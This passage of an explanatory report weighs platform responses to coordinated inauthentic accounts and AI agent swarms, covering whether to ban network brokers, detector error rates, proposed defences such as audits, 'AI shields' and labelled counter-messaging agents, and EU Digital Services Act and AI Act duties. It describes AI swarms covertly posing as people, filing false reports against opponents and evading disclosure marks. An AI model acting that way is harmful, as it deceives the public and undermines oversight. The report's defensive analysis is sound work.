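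But the ranking came from simulating the same post, and a platform would not have that information before a post spread. The simulation also showed every post to all of a user's followers. The top-ranked users might be hubs like Hana, whose contacts all belong to one community, so the result supports blocking influential accounts more than blocking bridges.

Banning accounts because they act alike can have little effect. When Verdolotti and colleagues banned the five users who ranked highest on coordination, low-quality content fell by less than half a percentage point. The researchers did not plant any organised campaigns in the network, so this isn't a fair test of the method against them. Still, the result suggests that similarity alone is a poor guide to who spreads the most harmful content.

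The comparison by Di Marco and colleagues suggests that the benefit of removing accounts depends on the campaign. Removing the accounts of the best-placed state-backed campaigns should have made a difference, while banning the coordinated accounts in the British election might have punished sincere party supporters for almost no benefit.

Detector errors are a stronger argument against simply banning brokers flagged as bots. In the earlier example where every broker was a person, banning only the flagged brokers would remove 60 people and no bots. Banning every flagged account would catch some bots but also remove hundreds more people.

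Genuine brokers may also do good that average users don't. Bruns (2026), in *How 'Structural Hole Spanners' Contribute to Depolarisation*, summarises a conference talk by Shengyi Gao about people who bridge communities on Weibo. Some steered discussion towards information and others towards emotional debate. In a simulation with AI agents, both kinds could reduce polarisation over time. The simulation is weak evidence about real people, but it fits the finding that multilingual users carry news between countries with few other connections.

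Corrections might discourage people who explore new subjects, even without a ban. *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people whose posts others tagged as misinformation had been exploring new political information beforehand. People new to a subject will probably make more mistakes than people who stick to what they know.

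An account's network position therefore seems more useful for deciding which suspected accounts to check first than for deciding which to ban. A platform could temporarily limit reshares from a suspected account in an important position while checking it, and ban the account only if it finds separate evidence of deception. Platforms have the records to test this. They could randomly assign some suspected accounts to priority review and measure whether fewer false posts cross between communities.

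### Proposed defences against AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously monitor for coordinated behaviour, with public audits. They prefer this to judging whether posts are true because it does not make anyone the arbiter of truth. The Telegram tests suggest that audits should report errors separately for each political community, since a low average error rate can hide a high rate for one of them.

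Schroeder and colleagues also suggest optional "AI shields" that label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. A wrong label would do less damage than a wrong ban, because the post would stay online and users could ignore the label. But they warn that swarms could file false reports to get real people who oppose them labelled.

Another proposal is to test detectors on simulated swarms. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulation, detectors that had worked on real Telegram data failed, mainly because the AI agents playing genuine channels wrote so much alike. By the detector's measure, the typical simulated channel was about 40 times as similar to others as the typical real one. Researchers would have to fix this before they could trust such a test. Detection on real platforms may also fail for the same reason if most people start writing with AI.

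The most controversial proposal is to use defensive AI agents to post clearly labelled counter-messages. Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most perilous option, because a government could use the agents to suppress dissent. They would allow it only under strict independent oversight.

They also propose an international network of researchers to share evidence, and measures to make manipulation less profitable. For example, platforms could refuse to pay for views of swarm content and publish audited figures on bot traffic. These measures would not require a perfect detector, but platforms may resist them because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that attract advertising.

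### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation, and to pay for independent audits every year. It does not ban bots or require platforms to label all of them. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data, which could finally show which reshare each user saw.

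The law also covers misleading signs of identity. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the company sold its blue "verified" badge without meaningfully checking who the buyers were.

The AI Act's main disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design AI systems that interact with people so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

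Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but left most of the disclosure duties in place. The amendments gave providers of existing generative systems a few extra months to add the machine-readable marks.

These duties should make openly automated accounts easier to recognise. Covert operators are unlikely to comply voluntarily, and they can run open-weight models that add no marks. Platforms will therefore still have to find covert accounts themselves, and regulators will have few ways to punish operators based outside their jurisdiction.
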